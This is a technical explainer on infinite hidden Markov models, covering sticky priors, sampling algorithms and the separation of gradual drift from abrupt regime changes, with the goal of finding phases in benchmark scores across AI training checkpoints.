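
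Beal and colleagues tested their algorithm on the sequence ABCDEFEDCB, repeated 30 times. The sequence has six letters, but a perfect description needs ten states, because B leads to C on the way up and to A on the way down. They started the algorithm with anything from 1 to 128 states, and each time it settled on ten, occasionally moving to nine or eleven. In the same way, two states for capability scores can have the same level and differ only in what tends to follow, so a score of 40% during a climb needn't belong to the same state as 40% during a decline.

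Their algorithm for fitting the model was only approximate, though, and Beal and Krishnamurthy later acknowledged that the original work hadn't been able to prove it correct. Teh and colleagues, including Beal, put the model on firmer ground with the hierarchical Dirichlet process, whose journal version appeared in 2006. They replaced the oracle with a Dirichlet process that supplies one list of states and overall weights, and gave each row a further Dirichlet process that reweights the same list:

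β ~ GEM(γ)

π_j ~ DP(α, β), for every state j

θ_k ~ H, for every state k

sₜ ~ π_{sₜ₋₁}

yₜ ~ F(θ_{sₜ})

Here π_j is row j of the transition matrix. The list is discrete, so different rows can lead to the same state. Teh and colleagues showed that averaging over the unknown weights recovers the two-level rule, so their "HDP-HMM" is the same model as the infinite hidden Markov model, except that it lacks the original's extra parameter favouring staying in the current state. Later work restored this feature as stickiness.

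### What the two concentration parameters control

The top-level parameter γ mainly controls how many states have an appreciable weight. The row-level parameter α controls how closely each row resembles the overall weights β. Across rows, the probability of moving to state k has mean β_k and variance β_k(1 − β_k)/(α + 1). If a state has an overall weight of 0.3, the standard deviation of this probability is 0.32 when α is 1 and 0.10 when α is 20.

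A small α therefore suits a process in which each state leads to only a few others, such as a run that goes through stages in a fixed order. As α grows, the rows become more alike, and in the limit they are identical. The next state then no longer depends on the current one, and the iHMM becomes a Dirichlet-process mixture that ignores time.

The two levels combine in a formula for the next state. If the process has left state j a total of n_j times, and n_jk of those moves were to state k (with staying put counted as a move from j to j), then

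probability of k next = (n_jk + α × β_k) / (n_j + α)

Suppose thirteen checkpoints consist of eight in state A followed by five in state B. Let α be 2, with overall weights of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for all unused states together. All four transitions from B so far have led back to B. The process next stays in B with probability 4.6/6, or 77%, returns to A with probability 1/6, or 17%, and enters a new state with probability 0.4/6, or 7%. Because A is on the shared list, the process can return to it even though B has never led to A.

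An iHMM can return to an earlier state, unlike many change-point methods, which look only for the times when a series changes. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) observes that after a change, such methods typically reset or gradually forget what they had learned. If accuracy rises and later falls back to its old level, an iHMM can put the early and late checkpoints in one state and pool their scores to estimate that state's level.

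Neither parameter specifically controls how long regimes last. Under the prior, the expected probability of staying in state k is β_k, the same as the expected probability of entering it from any other state. A state with weight 0.3 therefore has an expected probability of 0.7 of being left at each step, which is too high for what most people would call a phase of training. Enough data can outweigh the prior, but a short series may contain too few transitions to do so.

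The transition probabilities also stay the same throughout the series, which may be wrong for a training run in which changes are frequent early and rare later. *Generalized Infinite Hidden Markov Models* (Mignemi, Tancini and Bartolucci, 2026) lets each row of the transition matrix change over time and groups together the periods in which it is the same. In the paper's simulations, the standard iHMM tended to find too many states when the true transition probabilities varied.

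### Gibbs sampling

Analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample plausible sequences of states one after another, because there are too many possible sequences to list them all and compute each one's posterior probability. After enough steps, each sequence appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. If 80% of the sampled sequences have a boundary between checkpoints 40 and 41, the estimated probability of a boundary there is 80%.

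Gibbs sampling changes one label at a time. It starts from any sequence of labels, such as a random one, and goes through the checkpoints in order. At each checkpoint, it removes the current label and computes a weight for every existing state and for a new state. The weight is the product of the probability of moving from the previous checkpoint's state to the candidate, the probability of moving from the candidate to the next checkpoint's state, and the probability of the checkpoint's score under the candidate. It then draws a label at random in proportion to the weights.

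An extra checkpoint between the eight in A and the five in B, with a score of 36%, could belong to A, B or a new state. The α and overall weights stay the same, and the levels of A and B are treated as known, at 25% and 45%. Based on the counts on both sides, the transition part of the weight is 0.48 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.12 for a new state. The fit to the score is 0.089 for A and 0.198 for B. For a new state, the fit depends on H, and is about 0.193 if H is a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Multiplying the transition part by the fit for each state and rescaling gives probabilities of 27% for A, 58% for B and 15% for a new state.

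The 15% depends heavily on H. Widening H to a standard deviation of 100 points would spread the new state's probability over impossible scores, making a new state much less probable for this checkpoint. An analyst has to choose H as carefully as γ, since both affect how easily an intermediate score becomes a regime.

After each sweep through the checkpoints, the algorithm redraws the overall weights β. It can also redraw α and γ, which then need priors but not fixed values. Zhou and colleagues chose a prior for γ that avoids extreme values, because large ones generate too many states and very small ones cause numerical problems.

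One sweep takes about T × K operations, and the method converges to the true posterior if it runs long enough, but convergence can be slow. Suppose the current sequence wrongly splits one long regime into two states. To merge them, the algorithm has to relabel the checkpoints in one of the states one at a time, and most of the intermediate sequences are improbable because they contain extra switches. The algorithm can therefore keep both states for thousands of sweeps.

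### Beam sampling

Van Gael, Saatci and colleagues (2008), in *Beam Sampling for the Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, found a way to redraw the whole sequence at once. The forward-backward calculation can't handle infinitely many states directly, so they used random thresholds to cut the number down:

1. For each step in the current sequence, draw a threshold uₜ at random between 0 and the probability of the transition that the sequence makes there.
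2. Rule out every transition at that step with a probability below uₜ. Each row adds up to 1, so only finitely many transitions can be above the threshold.
3. Run the forward pass over the transitions that remain, counting them all equally.
4. Draw a state for the last checkpoint from the forward probabilities. Then work back to the start, drawing each state given the one that follows it.
5. Redraw the transition probabilities, the levels of the states, β, α and γ, and repeat.

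Suppose a row gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.03 to four states, and 0.01 to all the unused states together. If the sequence's current transition has probability 0.20, the threshold lies between 0 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.05 leaves three possible destinations, and 0.15 leaves two. A very low threshold could let in some of the unused states.

The forward pass can count the surviving transitions equally, even though one has a probability of 0.70 and another 0.06, because the more probable transition survives more of the possible thresholds. Over many repetitions, this exactly makes up the difference. The thresholds reduce computation without changing the posterior, so beam sampling isn't an approximation.

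A pass takes T × K² operations in the worst case. On a test series of 800 observations from four states, however, the thresholds soon left an average of just over one earlier state to consider for each current state, so a pass took closer to T × K operations.

The clearest comparison with Gibbs sampling used 4,050 measurements from a probe lowered down a borehole, where the level changes as the probe passes from one layer of rock to another. After the first 10,000 iterations, the beam sampler had found structure in the data and the Gibbs sampler had not. After both had run much longer, the Gibbs samples always put the leftmost and rightmost segments in the same state, while the beam samples did so only about 90% of the time. Van Gael and colleagues attribute this difference to the Gibbs sampler's slow movement. If they are right, the apparent certainty in the Gibbs samples is an artefact.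 The same error in analysing a training run would make it look certain that a model had returned to an earlier condition.

### The truncated approximation

A simpler approach is to set a limit L, well above the number of states anyone expects, and use an ordinary HMM with a special prior:

β ~ Dirichlet(γ/L, …, γ/L)

π_j ~ Dirichlet(α × β₁, …, α × β_L)

A Dirichlet distribution is a prior over lists of L probabilities that add up to 1, and it is the finite counterpart of a Dirichlet process. An L-state model that uses Dirichlet distributions in place of the iHMM's Dirichlet processes approaches the iHMM as L grows, which is why statisticians call it the weak-limit approximation. For moderate γ, the prior gives most of the L states very small weights. All rows of the transition matrix share these weights, β, so they tend to leave the same states unused. Each iteration of the sampler runs the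 forward-backward calculation on all L states, draws a complete state sequence, and then redraws the parameters.

Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011) used this method in *A Sticky HDP-HMM with Application to Speaker Diarization* to work out who was speaking when in recorded meetings. On simulated data from three states, with L set at 20, they found that the truncated version moved between plausible sequences faster than beam sampling did. Van Gael and colleagues had recommended beam sampling as the method of choice, but they had compared it with Gibbs sampling, so the two findings don't conflict.

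The truncated method is still used. *An Online Non-Stationary Simulation Optimization Approach Based on Regime Switching* (2025) describes counting the regimes by ignoring states whose weight is below a threshold and taking the most common count among the samples. The choice of threshold can also change the count. For example, a high threshold could exclude a state that covers only two of 154 checkpoints, even if those two make up an entire brief transition.

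Speed is rarely the deciding factor for benchmark series. With 154 checkpoints and L = 20, one forward pass takes about 61,600 multiplications, so a laptop can run many thousands of iterations. It makes sense to run the sampler several times, starting some runs from one state and others from many, and check that the runs agree. If the samples regularly use nearly all L states, L is too small.

All three algorithms work on a complete series and can use later scores to revise early labels. A company monitoring a run for dangerous abilities would need an online version that updates after each checkpoint. Yiu and colleagues develop an online version that allows a change of state only after a short batch of observations, so that a single odd score is less likely to create a regime. Larger batches reduce this risk further but delay the detection of real changes.

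### Reading the samples

The state numbers are arbitrary. State 3 in one sample may correspond to state 5 in another, so averaging the labels would be meaningless. Van Gael and colleagues instead calculated, for every pair of observations, the share of samples in which both fell in the same segment. In the resulting grid, long regimes appear as blocks along the diagonal, and a regime that returns also appears as a block away from it.

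The results most relevant to sudden gains are the probability of a boundary in each gap between tests and the difference in level across that gap. If the model's assumptions hold, a 95% boundary probability in one gap dates a change well. If three neighbouring gaps each have a probability of about 30%, most samples include a change there, but its timing varies among them. Neither result shows whether the change was a jump, because a sampler limited to flat levels must also place boundaries in a gradual rise.

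An iHMM can also be tested on how well it predicts new data, although good predictions don't show that its states correspond to anything real. Teh and colleagues trained an iHMM letter by letter on 20 sentences from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and it predicted 40 new sentences better than finite models with anywhere from 1 to 60 states. Van Gael and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 characters from the same book and tested it on the next 4,000. It used about 16 states and again beat the finite models, the best of which also had around 16. In the gene data, Beal and Krishnamurthy found that finite models stopped improving at about ten states, while the iHMM used more than 20, with far fewer connections between them. So two models can describe the same series well with very different numbers of states.

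## Regimes that last and regimes that return

A basic iHMM often splits one steady stretch of a series between several nearly identical states and switches rapidly among them. Its prior doesn't favor staying in the same state, so it penalizes switching only slightly, and the extra states can fit the noise.

### Why the basic model flickers

Suppose the true level is 25%, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, and ten scores happen to alternate between 21% and 29%. Two alternating states at 21% and 29% would make these scores about 25 times as likely as one state at 25% would. With α = 1 and an overall weight of 0.2 for each state, the iHMM's prior makes ten checkpoints in one state only about nine times as probable as ten that alternate between two. The posterior therefore favours the two alternating states over the single state by nearly three to one.

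The prior's penalty is small because the iHMM's counting rule makes any repeated transition more probable. Fox and colleagues point out that this also slows the sampler, because an alternating pattern reinforces itself once it appears.

They demonstrated the problem on simulated data from five states, each with a 98% chance of continuing at every step. The observations were symbols from a set of 20, with no measure of similarity between them. After 30,000 iterations, the basic model was still switching rapidly among redundant states, and it predicted new sequences worse than a version with stickiness. Flickering was less of a problem with numerical data, where nearby values help the model group observations. Benchmark scores are numerical, so they should be closer to this case.

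### The sticky prior

The sticky version adds a parameter κ to each row of the transition matrix:

π_j ~ DP(α + κ, (αβ + κδ_j)/(α + κ))

Here δ_j puts all its probability on state j, so κ adds weight only to staying put. Setting κ to zero gives the basic iHMM again. The prior mean chance of staying in state j is

(α × β_j + κ) / (α + κ)

With α = 1 and a state weight of 0.2, raising κ from 0 to 9 raises the state's continuation probability from 0.20 to 0.92. A state that continues with probability p lasts 1/(1 − p) checkpoints on average, so the mean stay rises from 1.25 to 12.5 checkpoints. *Infinite Structured Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (Huggins and Wood, 2014) uses the simpler formula κ/(α + κ), which leaves out the state's own weight and gives 0.90 and ten checkpoints. The omission makes little difference if that weight is tiny.

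In the example of the ten alternating scores, κ = 9 makes a single unbroken stretch about 200 million times as probable as alternation, which far outweighs alternation's 25-fold advantage in fit.

Stickiness also makes real changes harder to detect. With κ = 9, the mean probability of moving to another state with weight 0.2 falls from 0.20 to 0.02, and staying becomes 46 times as probable as that move. Suppose a training run was in a state with a level of 25% at the last checkpoint and may since have moved to one at 45%, again with 5 points of noise. Without stickiness, a new score above 35% makes the move more probable than staying. With κ = 9, that threshold rises to almost 40%. This helps protect against a stray checkpoint, but it can also hide a brief regime.

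The analyst can put a prior on κ and estimate it from the data. Fox and colleagues tested this on a fast-changing series, simulated from four states with only a 40% chance of staying in the same state at each step. The sticky model learned the low persistence as quickly as the basic one, though its results varied more. A series of 27 tests would contain much less information about κ than the simulated data.

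### Who spoke when

The main test was the speaker task, with recordings of 21 meetings. Fox and colleagues averaged the sound features over quarter-second blocks and gave each state a mixture of bell curves, since one person's voice doesn't fit a single curve well. The error rate is, roughly, the share of time with the wrong speaker label:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Sticky iHMM | 19.0% |
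| iHMM without stickiness | 23.9% |
| Dirichlet-process mixture that ignores time | 72.7% |
| Best system in a 2007 competition | 18.4% |

Running the sampler for longer on one difficult meeting lowered the sticky model's error rate to 17.8%. This is impressive because the competition system needed careful tuning on similar recordings, but centring the prior for κ/(α + κ) on 0.99 helped the sticky model a lot. When each state had only a single bell curve, the error rates were 35.0% with stickiness and 36.9% without, so the benefit of stickiness depended on the emission distribution.

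The basic model almost always had the higher likelihood, despite making more errors, because its extra states fitted the data more closely.

Finite models can also switch between states too rapidly. Li and La Camera (2025), in *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model*, fitted several to recordings from the taste area of rats' brains. For one data set, using a standard criterion that penalizes extra states gave eight states with very rapid switching. A prior that only encouraged staying in the same state reduced the number to seven, but the rapid switching continued. Requiring every state to have at least a 0.8 chance of staying gave three states and no rapid switching. Li and La Camera could justify that threshold because earlier work had found that such states typically last 300 to 1,000 milliseconds, but researchers have much less evidence about how long states last in a training run.

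### Other ways to control how long states last

The most probable length of a regime in a sticky iHMM is one checkpoint, however large κ is. If the chance of staying in a regime is 0.92 at each checkpoint, 8% of regimes end after a single checkpoint, and a regime that has lasted for 50 checkpoints is no more likely to end than a new one.

A hidden semi-Markov model instead draws a duration when it enters a state, counts down to zero and then moves to a different state. Huggins and Wood give the example of Morse code, in which dots and dashes have the same tone and differ only in length. The analyst can choose almost any distribution for the durations. For example, a Poisson distribution shifted to start at one checkpoint, with a mean of 12.5, would produce a one-checkpoint regime about once in 100,000 draws.

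This takes more computing, but not enough to matter here. By Zhou and colleagues' formulas, a forward pass over 154 checkpoints with 20 states would need about 536,000 operations instead of 61,600. Choosing the distribution of durations is harder, because a run with five regimes provides only five durations, and the end of the run cuts the last one short. Fox and colleagues had enough speaker turns to check that the sticky model's assumption about durations was reasonable.

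Zhou and colleagues kept the simpler structure but gave each state its own persistence:

κ_j ~ Beta(ρ₁, ρ₂)

π_j = κ_j δ_j + (1 − κ_j) π̄_j

κ_j is a probability, and π̄_j is an ordinary iHMM row that applies when the process doesn't automatically stay. In the standard sticky model, the sum α + κ controls how similar the states are both in how persistent they are and in which states follow them. This fits poorly when, for example, people in a circle speak in turn for equal times, because they are equally persistent but each is followed by a different speaker. The new version predicted held-out data much better than the sticky model on video of a mouse, but about equally well on recordings from a rat's brain. A training run whose phases come in a fixed order and differ greatly in length may not need the extra flexibility, since a small α + κ suits both features.

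The chance of staying in a regime can also change over time. In *The Recurrent Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (Słupiński and Lipiński, 2024), it depends on the latest observation. For example, a car can become more likely to start turning as it approaches an obstacle.

A left-to-right model cannot return to an earlier state. Huggins and Wood's example is chickenpox, since nobody who has had the disease can go back to never having had it. They also construct a version with unlimited states. The restriction on returning would be sensible for a skill that a network never loses once learned, but if accuracy fell back to its old level, the model would have to represent that level with a new state.

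*The Segmented iHMM* (Saeedi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for regimes that have a pattern inside them. At each step, the process either draws the next state from the current state's row of transition probabilities, as in an ordinary iHMM, or starts a new segment, with a probability that depends on the current state. It draws the first state of a new segment from a distribution common to all states. One segment can therefore contain several states that follow each other in a regular way. This might suit the pronoun test on which Pythia models seem to give one fixed answer throughout. If a model kept switching between the two fixed answers, a segmented iHMM could treat all the switching as one phase.

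Saeedi and colleagues compared error rates on four data sets. The simulated one had three regimes of three states each, with a 5% chance of changing regime at each step. One version of their model also used the current observation to predict a boundary, because an action such as saving a file may mark the end of a task.

| Data | iHMM | Segmented iHMM | Segmented, using observations |
|---|---|---|---|
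| Simulation | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Actions in photo-editing software | 30% | 25% | 16% |
| Wristband sensor | 27% | 18% | 34% |
| Fruit-fly movements | 36% | 37% | 34% |

The ordinary iHMM could use stickiness, so the comparison is fair. The segmented model clearly helped on three of the data sets, but using the observations nearly doubled its error on the wristband data. An analyst with one short series of scores and no correct labels couldn't tell which version to trust.

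### Returns and one-way breaks

Change-point models usually give each stretch of a series new parameters. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) treats them as special cases of hidden Markov models. In a common form, the states are numbered, and each can only continue or lead to the next.

Suppose eight checkpoints average 25%, the next five average 45%, and the last four fall back to 25%, as can happen in training. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, a change-point model estimates the final level from four scores, with a standard error of 2.5 points. An iHMM that reuses the first state estimates it from twelve scores, with a standard error of 1.4 points. But the difference between the early and late averages has a standard error of about 3 points, so the iHMM could easily assign scores that had fallen to 28% to the original 25% state.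 Even a real return to the old score doesn't mean the network's weights or internal workings are the same as before.

Economists have long used separate models for conditions that recur and for permanent breaks. Song (2011), in *Modelling Regime Switching and Structural Breaks with an Infinite Dimension Markov Switching Model*, fitted both with one sticky iHMM, using α = 1 and κ = 9 as in the example above. In each state, the model predicts the next value from the previous one or two. It also learns from the existing states what a new one is likely to look like. In each posterior sample, Song counted a change as a structural break if the new state occupied only one unbroken stretch of the series, and as regime switching if the state also appeared elsewhere.

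Song first simulated 1,000 observations from a switching process and 1,000 from a process with permanent breaks. The iHMM predicted the last 100 observations of each almost as well as the model specialized for that process, while the other specialized model did much worse.

The first real data set was the US real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) for 252 quarters from 1947 to 2009. Song found that the rate switched among an average of 3.4 states, with no sign of permanent breaks. The timing of the switches was often uncertain. The probability of a switch was 0.39 in the first quarter of 1973, around the oil crisis, and 0.18, 0.13, 0.32 and 0.19 in the four quarters starting in spring 1980. A switch sometime in those four quarters was therefore quite likely, though no single quarter stood out.

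US inflation showed both kinds of change in 1,152 monthly observations from 1914 to 2010. For July 1920, the probability was 0.3 for a break and 0.5 for a switch. The most recent months resembled periods before 1955, and a model with only permanent breaks could not have used those earlier periods. Over the last 200 months, Song's model assigned the observed values over 4,000 times the probability that an ordinary sticky iHMM did. The two models had the same prior for transitions, so this advantage came from the way Song's model learned about new states.

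Song acknowledges that a state that appears only once may not have had time to return. So if a training run ends on a plateau at a new level, that plateau will always count as a break.

### Unevenly spaced checkpoints

All these durations are in checkpoints, which is a problem when the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. With a 0.92 chance of staying, the mean stay of 12.5 checkpoints is 12,500 training steps late in a Pythia run but only about 2,500 at the start. Under the model, there is a 57% chance of at least one change in the first 512 steps, simply because the Pythia team saved so many checkpoints there.

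The remedy is to make the chance of a change depend on the amount of training between tests. If a state has a constant rate λ of ending per training step, then

probability of no change over a gap of Δ steps = e^(−λΔ)

A rate of about 0.000083 per step gives a 92% chance of no change over 1,000 steps and a mean duration of about 12,000 steps:

| Gap between tests | No change, fixed chance per checkpoint | No change, constant rate per step |
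|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 92% | 99.99% |
| 488 steps (512 to 1,000) | 92% | 96% |
| 1,000 steps | 92% | 92% |
| 10,000 steps | 92% | 43% |

Li and La Camera adjust for spacing with a simpler formula, 1 − Δ/(mean duration). It works well for their short time bins, but it would give 17% instead of 43% for a gap of 10,000 steps, and a negative probability for gaps longer than the mean duration.

Over a long gap, the process may also leave a state and return unnoticed. To allow for this, the analyst puts the rates of moving between states in a matrix Q and sets each diagonal entry so that its row sums to zero. The transition matrix for a gap of Δ is the matrix exponential e^(QΔ). If there are two states and the process leaves each at the rate above, the probability of being in the same state 10,000 steps later is 59%. This is 16 percentage points higher than the probability of never leaving, because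 it includes departures and returns between the two tests.

Ordinary iHMM software can do something similar if the analyst adds evenly spaced time points with missing scores. At those points, the forward pass applies the transition matrix and skips the score. In the repeated Pythia runs, later tests are 10,000 steps apart, so a grid with a point every 1,000 steps needs nine empty points between neighbouring tests. Including the earliest checkpoints requires a point at every step, and about 57 million multiplications per pass with 20 states. To keep the same mean duration, κ would also have to rise from 9 to about 9,600.

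A constant rate per step may still be wrong, because networks often change faster early in training. One alternative is a rate of 1/t at step t, which makes a change equally probable in every doubling of the training steps. Both this rate and the constant rate above predict about 12 changes from step 1 to step 143,000. But the constant rate predicts only 0.08 changes in the first 1,000 steps, while the 1/t rate predicts about seven. Fitting the model with both rates is worthwhile because a boundary that appears with only one of them depends heavily on the prior.

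## Telling slow drift from a new regime

Each state of an ordinary iHMM has a constant level, so the model fits a steady rise as a series of steps. Stickiness makes the steps longer but doesn't remove them.

### Why a ramp becomes a staircase

Suppose a model's true score rises by s points per checkpoint, and each measured score has noise with variance v. One flat state covering m checkpoints fits best at their average, so it is too high at the start and too low at the end. The squared misses add up to s²m(m² − 1)/12. Two flat states, one for each half, miss by much less, and the total falls by exactly s²m³/16. With bell-curve noise, the log-likelihood rises by that amount divided by 2v:

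gain from splitting in half = s²m³ / (32v)

The gain depends on the cube of the length, so a segment twice as long gains eight times as much from a split.

As an example, we assume a straight ramp of 64 checkpoints that rises 1 point per checkpoint, with v = 2.5 (a standard deviation of about 1.6 points). We also assume a penalty of 7 units of log-likelihood for each extra state, which is realistic for the sticky prior with κ = 9. Under that prior, staying was 46 times as probable as moving to a destination with weight 0.2, a penalty of ln 46, or 3.8. A new state's prior probability is also spread over many possible levels. If H has a standard deviation of 20 points and eight scores determine the level to within 0.56 points, this adds about ln(20/0.56), or 3.6.

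| Checkpoints in the segment | Gain from splitting it in half | Worth a cost of 7? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,277 | Yes |
| 32 | 410 | Yes |
| 16 | 51 | Yes |
| 8 | 6.4 | No |

Repeated halving therefore ends with eight "regimes" of eight checkpoints each, although nothing happened at any of the boundaries. A search over every possible set of boundaries would find eleven regimes of five or six checkpoints each, because the three extra states improve the fit by about 32 units and add 21 units to the penalty.

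More data make this worse. For a straight rise of R points over n checkpoints, with a cost of c per state, the best number of flat regimes is about

(nR² / (12vc))^(1/3)

Testing the same rise at eight times as many checkpoints doubles the number of regimes. Using a larger set of questions lowers v, which also adds regimes. The count therefore depends on how thoroughly someone tested the model as well as on how the model learned. Hidden Markov models have likewise split the smooth training of image classifiers into several states.

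A staircase has some recognisable features, such as steps of similar height and states that never return, but a skill that improved through several sudden gains could have them too.

### States that can change slowly

In *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, Bruijns, Lau and colleagues (2025) let each state change gradually while still treating it as the same state. They developed the model for mice learning a visual task. A striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, with high or low contrast, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse gets water for a correct turn, or a burst of noise and a one-second wait for a wrong one.

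A state in this model is a way of choosing between left and right. In session n, on trial t, the probability of a rightward choice is

P(right) = sig(f · w)

where sig(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The list f holds four features of the trial: the contrast on the left, the contrast on the right, a weighted average of recent choices, and a constant that allows for a bias to one side. The list w holds the active state's weight for each feature in that session. If the weight for right-hand contrast is 3 and the other weights are zero, the mouse turns correctly 95% of the time when a full-contrast patch is on the right and guesses when it is on the left.

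The weights of each state x follow a random walk from one session to the next:

w_{x,1} ~ N(0, 8I)

w_{x,n+1} ~ N(w_{x,n}, 0.04I)

N denotes a normal distribution, and the I means that the weights vary independently. A variance of 0.04 is a standard deviation of 0.2, enough to move a choice probability from 50% to 55%. Bruijns and colleagues call this drift the slow process. Weights can change only between sessions, and a state that goes unused in a session keeps its weights.

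The fast process is a move to a different state, which may be new. The model handles these moves with the same hierarchical Dirichlet process as an ordinary iHMM, truncated at 15 states. Each state has its own distribution of durations, as in *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (Johnson and Willsky, 2012). The prior on durations discourages stays of only a few trials, because states that brief could track the experimenter's sequence of left and right patches rather than the mouse's behavior.

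Either drift or a new state can therefore explain any change in behaviour between sessions. If one weight changes by d, drift lowers the log-likelihood by d²/(2 × 0.04), which is 0.5 for a change of 0.2 and 50 for a change of 2. If a new state lowered it by 7, as in the ramp example, the two penalties would be equal at a change of 0.75, which takes a choice probability from 50% to 68%.

### What the mice did

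The study covers 134 mice, with an average of 24.4 sessions and about 14,800 trials each. Bruijns and colleagues fitted a separate model to each mouse. They sorted the states into three types, corresponding to three stages of learning, by how often a mouse in that state would earn a reward on easy trials. The boundaries were 60% and 78%. Mice in the first stage ignored where the patch was. In the second, they usually responded well to one side of the screen and guessed on the other, and in the third they used information from both sides. Almost every mouse went through all three stages. The third took the most time, about 60% of sessions, and the second took the least.

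Describing one mouse, KS014, took eight states. State 3 began as a strong bias and improved by drift over several sessions, apparently using only the left side of the screen. State 6 arrived abruptly, with good performance on both sides. State 7 covered about 50 trials in which the mouse, by then quite competent, suddenly chose right almost regardless of the patch. States 3 and 6 both disappeared and came back in later sessions. A model with drift but no states could have followed the mouse's weights down and up again, but it could not have shown that an earlier behaviour had returned.

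New states appeared mostly at the very start of a session, which fits earlier findings that animals' behaviour tends to change between sessions. The model may exaggerate this pattern because it draws a starting state separately for each session, so a change at that point doesn't have to interrupt a state that was due to continue. However, Bruijns and colleagues chose the prior on starting states to avoid encouraging new ones.

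Fewer new states appeared as training went on, and much of the late improvement was gradual. *Exploring learning trajectories with dynamic infinite hidden Markov models*, an early version of the work, reported the same pattern in its abstract and added that late learning stayed gradual even when the task changed notably. Mice that learned slowly often had only a few states, which drifted from guessing to proficiency, although Bruijns and colleagues had expected these mice to need many.

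The weights changed more when a new state took a mouse into a new stage than they did over the whole time a typical state was in use. This is partly due to the prior, which makes large changes unlikely under drift. Sensitivity to contrast also rose steadily within states while biases hardly moved. This result is more convincing because the drift prior treats the two kinds of weight alike, so the difference must come from the mice.

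### Removing parts of the model

Bruijns and colleagues also fitted reduced versions of the model, hiding 10% of the trials in every session and checking how well each version predicted them. The version without drift, which could still use up to 15 states, predicted them only somewhat worse, but its long-lived states broke up into a staircase of short-lived ones. On average, the number of states covering more than 2% of a mouse's trials rose from 5.2 to 9.1, while the number covering more than 20% fell from 1.7 to 1.1.

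The opposite simplification, a model with a single state that could drift, predicted "perhaps surprisingly well", which they attribute to one state usually dominating a session. So a model in which all learning is gradual and a model in which all learning is sudden both come fairly close to the full model's predictive accuracy. Predictive accuracy gives some support for including both processes, but it is weak evidence about which one produced any particular improvement.

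Removing the separate durations caused a different problem, in which many fits settled on two extremely biased states, one for left and one for right, that alternated with the animal's choices. This is the same flickering that occurs in the basic iHMM, and such a model predicts almost nothing about hidden trials.

Simulated learners are a better test because the right answer is known. In one simulation, a single state improved by equal steps from poor performance to proficiency, and the model assigned nearly every trial to one state. It did the same when the improvement came in tiny steps on every trial, even though the model allows weights to change only between sessions. It also recovered simulations with two to nine states, with and without drift.

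The simulated learner's steps were equivalent to a drift variance of 0.0311, though, and the fitted model used 0.03, so the test shows that the method recognises gradual learning when its drift setting is about right. It doesn't show how the method would treat a learner that improved at three times that rate, but the ramp suggests that it might well split the learning into several states.

The equal steps also make the simulated learner an unusual random walk. Each step is 0.18, so over the 23 gaps between an average mouse's sessions, steps in one direction add up to about 4.1. A random walk with the same variance would typically end 0.8 from its starting point. The model still classified this improbably straight climb as drift because new states would have been even less probable.

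### The setting that separates drift from jumps

The drift variance is the weak point of the study, as Bruijns and colleagues acknowledge. Their model infers almost everything else, including how readily new states appear, but inferring this variance "proved problematic", so they fixed it at one value for every mouse and every session. They tried seven values from 0.01 to 0.24 and picked 0.04 because it best predicted held-out trials, though many of the settings they compared did almost as well. They also concentrated on small values to keep each state's identity consistent. That aim is reasonable, but it depends on what a state should mean, which can't be decided by comparing predictions.

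With the same assumed penalty of 7 for a new state and a variance of 0.01, a new state would become the better explanation once a choice probability rose from 50% to about 59% between sessions. With a variance of 0.24, the probability would have to rise to 86%. An improvement from 50% to 75% would therefore count as sudden at the low end of the tested range of variances and gradual at the high end.

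Held-out trials are a poor guide to this setting because the model is still fitted to about 90% of the trials in the same session. Those trials show how the mouse was behaving that day, whether the behavior arose through drift or a new state. Holding out whole sessions would be a harder test because the model would have to use its assumptions about change to predict the missing sessions from the others.

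The drift variance is easier to estimate in a model without states. *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning*, a study of animals trained to respond to sounds, used a similar model in which the weights drift from trial to trial but there are no states. It estimated a step size for each weight from the data, with a separate one for the gaps between sessions. Such a model can explain change only by drift, so the drift variance can be estimated fairly directly from the data. When the model can also add new states, a small variance with many states can fit about as well as a large variance with few.

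The simplest model with both kinds of change comes from Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*. The level μ follows a random walk with occasional jumps:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ηₜ + δₜ

Here ε is noise, η is a small random step with variance q, and δ is zero except at a jump, where it can be any size. On borehole measurements like those in Van Gael and colleagues' test of beam sampling, a standard method that assumed a constant level between changes and independent noise found far too many changes. The new method, which allows for drift and for noise correlated from one measurement to the next, gave a much more reasonable result.

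Their method penalizes each change in the fitted level by whichever is smaller, the square of the change divided by q or a fixed penalty. The fixed penalty applies to twice the log-likelihood, so a penalty of 7 on the log-likelihood becomes 14, and a change counts as a jump only if its square exceeds 14q.

This model gives the following results on the 64-checkpoint ramp, again with independent noise of variance 2.5. The last column gives the smallest jump that would justify a boundary between two flat stretches of 32 checkpoints each, ignoring chance variation in the noise.

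| Drift variance q per checkpoint | Best number of regimes for the ramp | Smallest jump worth a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1.5 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.8 points |
| 0.2 | 8 | 4.5 points |
| 0.3 | 7 | 5.0 points |
| 0.4 | 1 | 5.3 points |
| 1 | 1 | 6.8 points |
| 4 | 1 | 10.2 points |

The staircase hardly changes at first and then collapses. For a long ramp with slope s, a boundary in the middle improves the log-likelihood by

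(s² / 2q) × √(1 + 4v/q)

and this falls below 7 when q passes about 0.375. An analyst who chose 0.3 would report seven regimes, and one who chose 0.4 would report a single gradual improvement, from exactly the same scores. The critical value also depends on the slope. A ramp that rises 2 points per checkpoint stays in one piece only if q is at least about 0.96.

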